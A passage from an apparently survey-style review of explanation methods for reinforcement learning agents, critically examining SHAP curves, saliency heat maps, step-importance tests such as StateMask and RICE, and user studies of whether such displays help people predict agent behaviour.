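In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues warn of a misreading specific to curves over time, in which a jump in a feature's SHAP value is mistaken for a drastic change in its importance. They plot SHAP values for Swimmer, a simulated robot that moves by turning two joints. For one of the joints, the sideways speed of the robot's tip at first has a large positive SHAP value, which drops steeply around the tenth time step to become just as strongly negative, then rises again around the twenty-fifth. The SHAP values jumped because the action itself jumped at the same moments, and they have to add up to the action minus its average. The feature makes a large contribution in the same direction as the action throughout.

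A policy with one input shows why. Let the action be a = 0.8x, and let x average 0 over the background data. The SHAP value of x is then

φ = 0.8 × (x − 0) = 0.8x

When x falls from 1 to −1, its SHAP value falls from +0.8 to −0.8, but the agent follows the same rule throughout. The drop shows that x pushed the action up and then down, but it doesn't show that the agent began to treat x differently. When x passes through 0, its SHAP value is zero and a chart would show it in grey, even though the agent is just as sensitive to x at that moment as at any other.

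Sometimes a jump does mean that the effect of a feature has changed. Suppose the policy is a = 0.8xz, where z is a switch that is equally often +1 and −1, independent of x. If x stays at 1 while z flips from +1 to −1, the SHAP value of x goes from +0.4 to −0.4. To tell this case from the previous one, the reader has to see the feature's value as well as its SHAP value. The driving chart shows both.

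Changes in sign also make it hard to summarise a curve in one number. Beechey and colleagues prove that, with matching states, every feature's behaviour scores average zero over the agent's experience. For example, the distance scores +0.25 for turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. The same is true of prediction scores, but not of outcome scores. A feature that drives every action can therefore have the same average as one that the agent ignores. Engelhardt and colleagues avoid this by averaging the absolute SHAP values, which gives 0.8 for x in the first policy if x alternates between 1 and −1.

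### Rereading the driving chart

The theory also helps to judge the conclusions that Liessner and colleagues drew from their chart. The grey row for the distance to the limit after next is uninformative because that distance stayed at 150 metres. The row for the limit after next contained the same numbers as the row for the next limit, because the simulator sets the limit after next equal to the next limit when there is no second change of limit within range, which was always the case on this route.

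With matching states, two features that always have equal values get equal scores, because knowing one value is as informative as knowing the other. Both rows would therefore have had the same colours along the whole route, whatever the agent. With mixed states, the software might combine a next limit of 20 metres per second with a limit after next of 33, still 150 metres away. A grey row then means that the agent hardly reacted to the second number while the distance stayed at 150 metres. A good driver would not react to it either, since there is no second change in sight. The same driver might brake hard if a second, lower limit were 60 metres away, but this route doesn't test that.

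Liessner and colleagues also inferred from the row for the car's own speed that the agent tries to keep to a particular average speed. A simpler explanation is that the policy's action falls linearly as speed rises. The SHAP value of speed would then be proportional to the average speed in the background data minus the current speed, so the row would turn from red to blue exactly at the average speed of the test drive, even if the agent had no preferred speed. Recomputing the chart with a motorway drive as background would test this. If the turning point moves while the car drives as before, it reflects the background and not the agent's aim.

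The format also becomes unwieldy when an agent controls several things at once because, as Engelhardt and colleagues note, each action dimension has its own set of SHAP values. In Swimmer, the sideways speed of the tip strongly affects the control of one joint and hardly affects the other, so a single colour for its importance would be meaningless. Ant, a four-legged robot they also test, has 27 features and 8 action dimensions, so it would need 216 curves.

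### Effects that carry over from earlier steps

A chart that explains each step separately takes the state at that step as given, even though the agent's earlier actions helped produce it. If the car braked at 200 metres, it will be slower at 270 metres. The chart will show the low speed as important at 270 metres without linking it to whatever made the car brake.

Suppose a car sets its acceleration to half the gap between the speed limit and its own speed, and its speed one second later is its current speed plus that acceleration. If the limit had been 1 metre per second higher for a single step, the car's acceleration at that step would have been 0.5 higher. At the next step, its speed would have been 0.5 higher and its acceleration 0.25 lower. The earlier limit therefore affects the later action, but a chart of the later step has no row for it, because the chart includes only the speed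 and limit at that step.

Wang and colleagues measure such effects with a causal model. They start from a diagram that shows which variables influence which others, and use recorded episodes to learn a function for each variable from its direct causes. The part of a recorded value that the function can't account for counts as noise. To explain a particular action, they keep the noise as it was, change one feature by a small amount δ, and recompute everything that depends on it:

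importance = | action after the change − actual action | / δ

To cover several time steps, the method links copies of the diagram, one per step, and assumes that the same relations hold at every step. One can then change a feature or an action at an early step and follow the effect to the last step. In the car example above, the earlier limit would have an importance of 0.25 for the later action.

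Wang and colleagues apply this to a five-step game of blackjack. The noise includes which cards are drawn, so the recalculated game keeps the same cards where possible. Using a variant of the formula that measures changes in the Q-value, they find two patterns that separate explanations of each step could not have shown. The player's total is about equally important at every step, because a point added early is still there at the end. Earlier actions become more important the closer they are to the final decision.

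The method counts causal links in the world, so it can assign importance to an input that the network doesn't use. In another test, a car observes its distance from the start and its distance to the end, but its policy uses only the second. An ordinary saliency method gives the distance from the start a score of zero. Wang and colleagues' method gives it the same peak importance as the distance to the end, about 0.5, because a car that had travelled further would have less road left. That score is reasonable as a measure of causal influence, but it would mislead an engineer who wanted to know which input the policy uses.

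The results also depend on the choice of δ and on the causal diagram, which Wang and colleagues assume is known, and errors in the learned functions bias the scores. In blackjack, adding one to the player's total usually leaves the action unchanged, so the basic formula gives the total zero importance at most steps, even though it is crucial. Wang and colleagues expect difficulties with images, which have too many variables with overly complex relations, and this rules out most of the games in which people have watched replayed saliency maps.

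### The colour scale

Even correct scores can mislead if the display rescales them. Suppose a chart shows two features at two time steps:

| Feature | Score at step 1 | Score at step 2 | Colour strength, each step scaled separately | Colour strength, one scale for both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.02 | 0.80 | 100% and 100% | 2.5% and 100% |
| Speed limit | 0.01 | 0.40 | 50% and 50% | 1.25% and 50% |

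If the software divides the scores at each step by that step's largest score, the two steps look identical, even though the second step's scores are 40 times as large. A video heat map scaled this way shows a bright patch in every frame, even when nothing in the frame made much difference. Viewers can still see which feature mattered most within a frame, but they can't tell which frames mattered.

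In their analysis of different values of δ, Wang and colleagues suggest dividing all scores by the highest one across all features and time steps. This preserves the differences between steps, but a single extreme step makes the rest look pale. If a third step in the table had a score of 8, the 0.80 would drop to a tenth of full strength. Two episodes scaled this way also can't be compared by colour, because each has its own maximum. The fixed scale that Liessner and colleagues use avoids both problems, because the same colour means the same contribution on every drive, up to the ends of the scale.

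### What a labelled curve can support

An importance curve can still support a precise statement if its maker says what output it explains, what it compares that output with, and how the scores relate to the colours. For example, the score of +1.45 for the speed limit in the driving chart means that the high limit contributed 1.45 to the difference between the car's action and its average action over the test drive, on a scale where full acceleration is 1. This is useful to know about the car, though it doesn't show whether the limit improved the return.

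A description of the baseline should include where the background states come from and how they fill in missing features. The number of states seems to matter less. In six simulated tasks, Engelhardt and colleagues compared SHAP values based on small background sets with values based on 1,000 states, and five states were enough to keep the error within what they considered tolerable. But they drew all these states from episodes of the same agent in the same task, so the result doesn't show that background states from a town drive could be replaced with states from a motorway drive.

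With mixed states, a coloured row is stronger evidence than a grey one. A feature that the network never uses scores exactly zero under this method, so a non-zero score, if computed exactly, proves that the network responds to the feature in at least some combinations, though these may never occur in practice. The strong colours in the row for the current speed limit are therefore good evidence that the driving agent uses it. This could help find faults, such as a car responding to an input that it was supposed to ignore. The inference fails with matching states, as the distances on the road signs show.

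Experts can still get the interpretation wrong. Beechey and colleagues report that in their 2023 paper they accidentally swapped the scores of two features in a taxi game and then explained the result by looking at only some of the feature combinations. They now recommend treating an interpretation as a hypothesis to test. In a game of Minesweeper, for example, some unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome scores. One possible explanation was that observing these squares made the agent more likely to open them, which would lower its expected return. To test this, they computed how much each unopened square contributed to the probability of opening it. The contributions were positive, as the hypothesis predicted, but the outcome scores alone had not guaranteed this.

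## Tests that change the agent's inputs or actions

If the driving chart is faithful, hiding the current speed limit from the car should change its driving a lot, because the speed limit's row has some of the strongest colours, while hiding a feature with a pale row should change it little. Researchers test this by using the display to rank features, parts of the screen or time steps, then checking whether altering the top-ranked ones changes the agent's behaviour more than altering the bottom-ranked ones.

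Such tests can show that a display misleads, because even people who read an inaccurate chart correctly get a wrong picture of the agent, but they can't show that a display helps, because people may misread a faithful chart or learn nothing useful from it. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that a user study alone might measure only how convincing a map looks, rather than how faithful it is.

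### Hiding one feature at a time

Engelhardt and colleagues ran the most direct test of SHAP scores on agents, using six simulated control tasks. In one, the agent lands a spacecraft on the moon. In the other five (Swimmer, Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant), it moves a robot forward as fast as possible.

They first gave each feature a single importance score for the whole task. The score combines the feature's separate SHAP values for all the joints or engines that the agent controls:

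importance of feature j = (1/A) × Σ [ average of |φⱼₐ| / σₐ ]

The sum runs over all A joints or engines. φⱼₐ is the mean absolute SHAP value of feature j for joint a over 1,000 recorded states. σₐ is the standard deviation of that joint's action, and dividing by it prevents a joint with a wide range of actions from dominating the score.

They then hid one feature from the agent by replacing its value at every time step with its average, ran 100 episodes, and repeated this for each feature. If the importance scores are a good guide to performance, hiding a more important feature should lead to a lower return, so the correlation between importance and return should be close to −1.

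| Task | Number of features | Correlation between importance and return | Share of the variation in return that importance accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.909 | 83% |
| Lunar lander | 8 | −0.829 | 69% |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.687 | 47% |
| Ant | 27 | −0.557 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.530 | 28% |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.036 | 0.1% |

In the two tasks at the top, the scores predicted fairly well which features the agent could do without. In Walker2d, Ant and HalfCheetah they were a rough guide, and hiding a feature with a low score often did more damage than hiding one with a high score. Engelhardt and colleagues watched recordings of the worst cases and found that the robot had fallen over or entered a state in which the simulator ends the episode. A feature can have little influence on most actions but be essential when the robot starts to tip over, and averaging over all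 time steps hides this.

In Hopper, hiding any feature caused almost the same collapse, so no ranking could have predicted the results. To find out whether the task requires every feature, Engelhardt and colleagues trained new agents, each with one feature missing. Most reached a return of around 3,000 or more, compared with about 3,660 for the agent that could observe everything. The exceptions were the agents without the angle of the thigh, the angle of the torso or the angular velocity of the foot. So an agent can learn to hop without most of the features, but the original agent depended on all of them. Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that the scores fail in tasks where a small error can cause an irreversible fall. Swimmer can't fall, which fits this explanation, but they leave the question to future research.

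The result for Hopper doesn't show that the SHAP values were wrong, because they explain the agent's actions, not its return. But people reading a chart are likely to conclude that the agent doesn't need a feature whose row is pale, and in Hopper this would have been wrong for every such feature.

Hiding one feature at a time can also understate how much the agent needs it. When Engelhardt and colleagues hid several features that had seemed dispensable individually, performance often broke down completely. One possible reason is that some features can substitute for others, as the two readings on the road sign could. Average returns can also hide large differences between episodes. When the Swimmer agent could not observe the angle of its front tip, it had to guess which side the tip was on. It swam very well in episodes where it guessed correctly and came to a standstill in the others.

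The experiment does not test whether a temporal chart correctly shows when each feature matters. Each feature had one score for the whole task, so a chart could pass even if its colours changed at the wrong moments. A better test would hide a feature only during the steps where its row is brightest, then only during the same number of steps where its row is pale, and compare how much the agent's performance drops.

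The finding that SHAP needs only about five background states comes from another experiment in the same study. Engelhardt and colleagues recorded ten episodes for each task, which gave 10,000 states for each robot and about 1,700 for the lander. They selected between 1 and 100 background states from these, either at random or by clustering, which groups similar states and uses the centre of each group.

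With random selection, the error relative to SHAP values based on 1,000 states shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of background states, so halving the error took four times as many states. Clustering gave smaller errors. In the fitted curves for Swimmer, ten random states give an error of about 0.10 standard deviations of the action, and ten clustered states about 0.02. Clustering is worth doing because it takes seconds, whereas computing SHAP values for 1,000 states can take hours. It makes long charts faster to compute, but even a precisely computed chart for Hopper would be a poor guide to which inputs the agent can do without.

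### Benchmarks of heat maps

Huber and colleagues tested heat maps on agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They compared five methods that alter parts of the picture and measure how the agent's output changes, including the blur method by Greydanus and colleagues and SARFA by Puri and colleagues.

One test, which other researchers developed for image classifiers, replaces what the network has learned with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. If a heat map reflects what the agent has learned, it should change considerably. Huber and colleagues ran this check on 1,000 frames from each game. Maps made with LIME, a method that scores whole segments of the picture, stayed very similar to the originals on one of three similarity measures. Maps made by blurring patches depended less on the output layer than maps made by covering them,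 even though the two methods are almost the same in theory. To find the cause, Huber and colleagues tried covering the patches in black instead of blurring them, and scoring only the chosen action instead of all actions. The output layer turns the patterns the network has detected into scores for the actions, so a map that changes little when this layer is randomized is weak evidence about why the agent preferred one action to another.

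Their other test starts with a fully covered frame and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 percent of the frame, beginning with those the map marks as most important. If the map is faithful, the network's output for the action it originally chose should recover quickly. Huber and colleagues decided against the reverse test, covering the important pixels first, because it is too similar to the way these maps are made.

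They measured the Q-value of the chosen action, which largely reflects how good the agent's situation is, and the *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the situation as a whole. The methods performed quite differently on these two outputs. A map that is good at showing why the agent expects a high score may therefore be poor at showing why it chose a particular action, such as moving left.

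The settings of each method, such as the size of the patch, also matter. Researchers often adjust them by hand until the maps look reasonable, which favours maps that match what people expect to see. Huber and colleagues instead tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chose among them by how well the maps did in the uncovering test.

### Moving objects in the game

The game would never produce a half-covered frame, so the network's response to one may be arbitrary. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) avoids this by changing the game's state instead of the picture. It uses ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object, and the game then draws an ordinary frame.

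An initial survey of 90 papers found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, with 46 claims in total. In all 46, researchers took bright areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of what the agent was doing. They ran further experiments for only three of the claims. In one of these, researchers suspected that an agent had memorised its route through Ms. Pac-Man, so they placed an extra pellet next to the route, and the agent did not eat it. Other claims would be hard to test. One was that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

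Atrey and colleagues recommend breaking each claim into three parts: which objects are salient, what the agent has learned to recognise, and what behaviour results. They then tested three such claims using blur maps, gradient maps, and maps made by masking whole objects.

The first claim was that agents in Breakout recognise a partly finished tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. This interpretation is popular, and Greydanus and colleagues' description of a "tunneling mode" is an example of it. If it is correct, the bright patch should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways. The saliency on the tunnel became weaker when they shifted it to the left and stronger when they shifted it to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern. So the brightness depended on the tunnel's position as well as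 its presence. The experiment measured the maps and not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at some tunnels, but a bright tunnel in one video is not good evidence that it does.

The second claim concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. This suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways:

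- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps
- changing it to a random number at similar intervals
- fixing it for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and making it count down

If saliency on the score shows how the agent uses it, changes to the score that disrupt the agent's play should also change the saliency. The agent earned less reward when the score was altered, often because it died early, and the size of the loss depended on the alteration. But the saliency on the score hardly changed. For the maps made by masking objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only between 0.04 and 0.27. A viewer who saw only the maps couldn't have told whether the score was guiding the agent or disrupting its play.

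Even so, the map had drawn attention to the displayed score, which few people would expect an agent to rely on, and the experiment confirmed that tampering with the score harms the agent's play. The map was useful for deciding what to test, but it couldn't show how the agent used the score.

The third claim was that the agent in Amidar watches for nearby enemies to avoid them, because enemies seemed to become brighter as they approached. Atrey and colleagues measured the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames and concluded that there was no correlation. That is slightly too strong, because their figures for the blur maps show a weak correlation for all five enemies, between −0.19 and −0.32, so nearer enemies were somewhat brighter. More importantly, when they changed the enemies' positions themselves, the correlation lay between −0.13 and 0.13 for the blur maps and was even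 closer to zero for the other two kinds of map. Distance therefore probably wasn't what made nearby enemies look brighter in ordinary play.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, good for suggesting hypotheses to test by other means. They studied only two games and agents trained with a single algorithm, so their results don't show how often claims based on saliency maps are wrong. But each of the three claims they tested seemed obvious from the video, and the experiments gave each one less support than one would have expected. A user watching a replayed saliency map usually cannot run such experiments.

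### Series with many features and many time steps

A feature-by-time chart has to identify both the right moment and the right feature. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested these separately in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. Their networks were classifiers rather than agents, and each assigned a complete series of measurements to one of two classes.

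They generated random series with 50 features and 50 time steps, then added a constant to certain features at certain steps if the series belonged to one class and subtracted it if it belonged to the other. They therefore knew which cells held the information, and a good saliency map should highlight only those. They made 70 such datasets and tested ten saliency methods, including several related to SHAP, on four types of network. They reported results only for networks that classified more than 95 percent of the series correctly.

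Most combinations of saliency method and network failed. They tended to find the time steps that contained information but marked almost every feature at those steps as important. In many cases they did little better than a random ranking. The type of network mattered more than the saliency method. The same data gave much clearer maps when the network treated the whole series as a picture, or when the series had only one feature. Ismail and colleagues therefore attribute the failures to the mixture of time and features in the input, but leave the exact mechanism open.

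Their correction, *temporal saliency rescaling*, separates the two questions. It blanks out all the features at one time step, recomputes the saliency map, and adds up how much the map has changed. This total is the time step's score. For time steps with a score above a threshold, it then blanks out one feature at a time and calculates a score for each feature in the same way. The final importance of a cell is

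importance = time score × feature score

Suppose step 20 has a time score of 10, and at that step speed has a feature score of 3 and temperature has a feature score of 0.1. Speed then gets an importance of 30 and temperature gets 1, even if the original map showed both as equally bright.

The correction improved the maps, but they still weren't good. Ismail and colleagues scored each map on a scale where 1 means it marks all the informative cells and no others. For one type of network, the correction raised a simple gradient method's score from 0.33 to 0.40 when the informative block was always in the middle, and from 0.23 to 0.34 when the block moved from series to series. The correction also requires far more computation, because each blanked-out step or feature needs a new map.

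This failure does not transfer directly to the driving chart, because the driving agent's network receives one time step at a time. Time is not part of its input, so it can't be confused with the features. The risk is greater for agents that read a history of past observations, and for methods like EDGE that train a second network on whole episodes. For these, the results suggest that a bar showing which steps mattered is easier to make accurate than a chart that also shows which features mattered at each step. The results come from classifiers, so this would need to be tested on agents.

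Ismail and colleagues also found that when they removed the features each method had marked, the methods with the steepest drop in accuracy were usually among the worst at finding the informative cells. So a large effect in a removal test doesn't prove that a display has marked the right ones.

The result of a removal test can also depend on how the feature is removed. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) studied networks that use 28 measurements, taken every hour for 48 hours, to predict whether hospital patients will die. Hiding a patient's blood pressure at ten o'clock removes little information if the network still receives the eleven o'clock reading. Hiding all later readings as well can prevent this, but it removes far more data for a method that marks early readings as important than for one that marks late readings,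 which makes the first method appear more faithful. The paper compared this approach with hiding readings only until the value has changed substantially. The ranking of the established methods changed, although the paper's own method came first each time. A faithfulness result for an agent whose observations change slowly could depend on the same choice.

Delayed effects are another difficulty. Leung and colleagues built artificial series in which the correct answer switches from 0 to 1 when a spike appears in one feature. In a second version, the answer switches two time steps after the spike. Feature Importance in Time, which measures a reading's effect only on the prediction at the same step, scored 0.80 out of 1 at locating the spike in the first version and 0.002 in the second. Leung and colleagues' method, which adds up a reading's effects on the next ten predictions, scored almost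 1 in both. If an agent has a memory, a display that explains each action only from the current observation could miss earlier causes in the same way.

### Randomising actions at the marked steps

The natural way to test a display that marks time steps is to change the agent's actions at those steps. In *StateMask*, Cheng and colleagues let the agent play normally until the stretch of the episode that a method marked as most important, made it act at random throughout that stretch, and then let it finish the game. If the stretch was decisive, the final reward should change a lot.

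In *RICE*, Cheng and colleagues state the score for this test as

fidelity = log(d / d_max) − log(l / L)

Here d is the average change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the stretch and L is the length of the episode. The second term corrects for length, because acting at random for longer lowers the reward more wherever it happens. A stretch that covers 10 percent of the episode and causes half of the largest possible change scores log 5, or about 1.6 with natural logarithms. A stretch that causes the same change but covers 40 percent of the episode scores about 0.2.

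Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with EDGE and with two methods that use the agent's own value estimates to find important steps. They used 500 episodes from each of ten games and stretches of 10 to 40 percent of the episode. StateMask scored highest in every game at every length. Its lead over EDGE was especially large in the most complicated games, the card game DouDizhu and the strategy game StarCraft II, where episodes are long. But StateMask learns which steps matter by replacing actions with random ones, and the test also replaces actions with random ones. A similar overlap led Huber and colleagues to reject one of their tests. The results support the conclusion that StateMask finds the steps where random actions do the most damage, but not that it would score highest under every definition of importance.

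Retraining provides more independent evidence. If the marked steps decide who wins, an agent that practises from those steps should improve more than one that practises from other steps. In the StateMask paper, practising from the marked steps raised the agent's winning rate by 1.9 percentage points in Pong, 2.4 in Connect 4 and 0.5 in DouDizhu. These gains were small, though larger than those from steps chosen by the rival methods. The comparison did not include steps chosen at random.

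In the RICE paper, Cheng and colleagues compared retraining from steps that their explanation method had marked as critical with retraining from randomly chosen steps. Both versions start some episodes from the selected steps and others from the usual starting point, and give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

| Task | Return before retraining | After, with random steps | After, with critical steps | Share of the gain that random steps also achieved |
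|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 | 86% |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,970 | 3,983 | 94% |
| Reacher (a robot arm) | −5.79 | −3.11 | −2.66 | 86% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,132 | 2,139 | 94% |
| Autonomous driving | 10.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 | 21% |

In the four robot tasks, most of the improvement came from the retraining method, and it hardly mattered which steps the agent practised from. In the driving task, the choice of steps accounted for most of the gain. This may be because a walking robot repeats similar movements, so almost any step is good practice, whereas a drive may depend on a few difficult moments. If so, step-importance bars would be most informative for tasks that depend on a few such moments. Steps marked by the original StateMask led to almost the same results as those marked by the simplified version in RICE (16.3 in the driving task, for example), and the simplified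 version took about 17 percent less time to train.

Practising only from the critical steps lowered the return in the driving task from 10.3 to 7.6. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the agent adapts to those situations at the expense of others. Starting a quarter or a half of the episodes from critical steps worked best. *MAGIC-MASK*, which extends StateMask to several agents that share information, lists the original method's heavy computation and limited exploration as further weaknesses.

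Cheng and colleagues note in the RICE paper that a step can be critical even when the agent already takes the best action there. In Pong, the moment before the paddle meets the ball is decisive whether the agent plays it well or badly. A developer who uses a step-importance bar to look for mistakes would therefore still have to check whether the agent made any at the marked steps.

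## Experiments on predicting actions and describing strategy

To find out whether people can use a display, researchers give it to one group, withhold it from another, and compare how well the two groups predict the agent's actions or describe its strategy.

### The missing direct test

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with a feature-by-time chart, but engineers in many fields draw these charts, so a study may have gone unnoticed.

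The step-importance bar has come closer to a direct test. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes a study in which the StateMask team recorded games with a colour bar behind each frame to show the importance of each state, then gave participants a questionnaire. In the StateMask paper, Cheng and colleagues claim that their method helps people understand an agent better than earlier methods do. Cheng, Yu and Xing all worked on StateMask, and their survey reports no scores and lists the study under qualitative evaluation. If the questionnaire asked only for opinions, it could not show that participants knew more about the agent.

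*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network, VisionMask, to make heat maps of the parts of a frame that the agent needs. If it works, the agent chooses the same action when it receives only the highlighted parts, and favors no action when it receives only the rest. The abstract of what appears to be a later version, also called *Why The Agent Made That Decision*, claims a significant improvement in human understanding. But VisionMask explains single frames, so even a convincing user study of it would not test charts or bars.

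The controlled experiments on prediction and description also used heat maps of game scenes, so they are indirect evidence about charts. A heat map marks a place on the screen, and viewers have to work out what matters about it, whereas a chart names each feature and can show its value. Still, the experiments address whether importance scores teach people anything they could not learn by watching the agent, and that question applies to both kinds of display.

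### Object maps in place of screenshots

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, tested maps that score whole objects in Ms. Pac-Man. Their software finds each object in the frame, paints over it in the background colour, and calculates

score of the object = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)

Here a is the action the agent has chosen, s is the original frame and s′ is the frame without the object. If the agent's estimated return is 10 with a pellet and 8 without it, the pellet scores +2. A ghost usually has a negative score, because the agent's estimated return is higher without it. The map shows each object as a shape shaded according to its score.

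Forty people recruited at the University of Pittsburgh first did a matching task. They watched a five-second clip twice, then saw three object maps, from before, during and after the last important move, and judged whether the maps came from that clip. In half of the 20 trials, the maps came from another clip in which Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so participants could not rely on position alone.

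Participants were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5 percent in the first half of the trials to 65.5 percent in the second, which suggests that people need practice with such maps. Iyer and colleagues also pooled the answers of all 40 participants and found an area under the curve of 0.81. For a randomly chosen matching trial and a randomly chosen non-matching trial, there is an 81 percent chance that more people said "match" for the matching one. A typical individual did much less well than the pooled group.

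The second task was to predict the agent's next move. Participants watched a clip that stopped just before an important decision. Half then saw three screenshots from the clip, and the other half saw the object maps for the same three frames. Over ten trials, the map group predicted 58.0 percent of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5 percent. If the spreads that Iyer and colleagues report are standard deviations, a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 points in favour of screenshots to 9 points in favour of maps, which would rule out a large average benefit from the maps but not a modest one.

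The results differed widely between trials, which the average does not show. The screenshot group did better in the second trial (p = 0.027), while the map group did better in the third (p = 0.007) and the ninth (p = 0.025). In the ninth, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Three quarters of the screenshot group predicted left, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry. In the map group, 60 percent correctly predicted down, citing the dark shapes below.

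This suggests that maps help when an agent's goals differ from those a person would have in its place. The evidence for any single trial is weak, though. A strict correction for testing ten trials would require a p-value below 0.005, and none of the three meets it. The evidence that the better display varied from trial to trial is stronger, because a single test covers all ten trials (p = 0.005).

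The comparison also put the maps at an unnecessary disadvantage. They replaced the screenshots, so participants who saw them could not see the walls or easily tell a cherry from a pellet. Overlaying the maps on the screenshots would have kept this information. But the maps also had an unusual advantage. The formula uses the action that the agent has already chosen, so the map of the decision frame depends on the action participants had to predict. Participants who saw the maps still did no better on average. Iyer and colleagues suspect that the training was too short and that testing people in groups, with a projector and paper answer sheets, hurt their performance.

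### Heat maps and reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, gave people much more time. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent is a tank. At each decision, it must attack one of four objects on a map. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. Whenever it destroys something, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

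They tested two kinds of explanation. The first was a set of five heat maps, each of which shows how strongly the agent's estimates respond to one property of the objects, such as their health or whether they are friend or enemy. To make the friend-or-enemy map, for example, the software turns a friend into an enemy and records how the output changes. The second kind was a set of *reward bars*. The agent has a separate network for each of six types of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and the bars show the future reward of each type that it expects from each possible attack:

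Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

This splits the expected return by the source of the reward, whereas temporal reward decomposition splits it by when the reward arrives.

The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. None were computer science students or had taken a course in AI, but 78 percent had played strategy games for at least ten hours. One group saw the heat maps, one saw the reward bars, one saw both, and a control group saw neither. All four groups saw the game map, the agent's attack and the change in score.

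In a two-hour session, each person worked through 14 decisions by the same agent. For each one, they studied the map, predicted which object the agent would attack, and gave their reasons. They learned what the agent had done and saw the explanation only after answering. They had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. Finally, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions. Anderson and colleagues scored these descriptions against four basic concepts, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score. Each concept was worth 25 percent, with small bonuses for subtle points and small deductions for errors.

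Anderson and colleagues report their results mainly as statistical tests. The last column of the table, calculated from their F values, shows how much of the variation in scores each difference accounts for.

| Comparison of description scores | F | p | Share of the variation in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 8.37 | 0.005 | 12% |
| Everyone with reward bars against everyone without | 6.45 | 0.012 | 5% |
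| Everyone with heat maps against everyone without | 3.00 | 0.086 | 2% |

Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the control group. The tests didn't compare this group with the people who had reward bars alone, so they don't show whether the heat maps added anything. The evidence for the bars is better, and the small difference in favour of the maps could be chance.

The written answers are consistent with this. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen reward bars. All eight people who noticed a flaw in the agent's estimates had also seen them. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked its allies at random, and it had learned to expect penalties for attacking allies even when it attacked an enemy. One participant wrote that it "appears to be afraid" of maps full of friendly forts.

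The agent behaves differently when it is about to die, for example by going on what Anderson and colleagues call "suicide" missions when its health is low. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, ten had seen heat maps, compared with about half of all participants. If the maps made no difference, a split at least this favourable to them would occur about 15 percent of the time. For the eight people who found the flaw with the help of reward bars, the corresponding probability is less than half a percent.

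Describing the agent well did not reliably go with predicting its actions. Anderson and colleagues report no overall winner on prediction, because the best group changed from one decision to the next, and no group improved as the session went on. The decisions fell into several kinds:

- At four of the 14, at least three quarters of the control group predicted correctly, so explanations could add little.
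- At two, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and every group did no better than guessing.
- At another, the agent left an ally in danger and attacked an enemy elsewhere. Overall, 77 percent of participants got this wrong, and 68 percent of those who got it right had seen reward bars.
- At three, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best.

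At some decisions, participants who saw both explanations (maps and bars) often tried to use everything they had seen. At the sixth decision, control participants could simply reason, correctly, that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. One participant with both explanations tried to combine the agent's own health, whether each object was a friend or an enemy, and a supposed preference for healthy enemies, and predicted the wrong target. On every decision, having both explanations also added more time than the sum of what the maps and the bars each added alone. Participants in this group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

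Everyone who had only reward bars wrongly predicted one of the two decisions that every group found hard. Anderson and colleagues explain that the key factor was the agent's own health, which the heat maps would have shown. Some participants who had both the bars and the maps used the maps to reason to the right answer.

How Anderson and colleagues introduced the maps may have affected the results. They told participants that the maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". The comparison is easy to grasp, but it may lead people to conclude that the agent hasn't seen an object that isn't highlighted, when the object may just have had no effect on the agent's estimates.

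### Which moments to show

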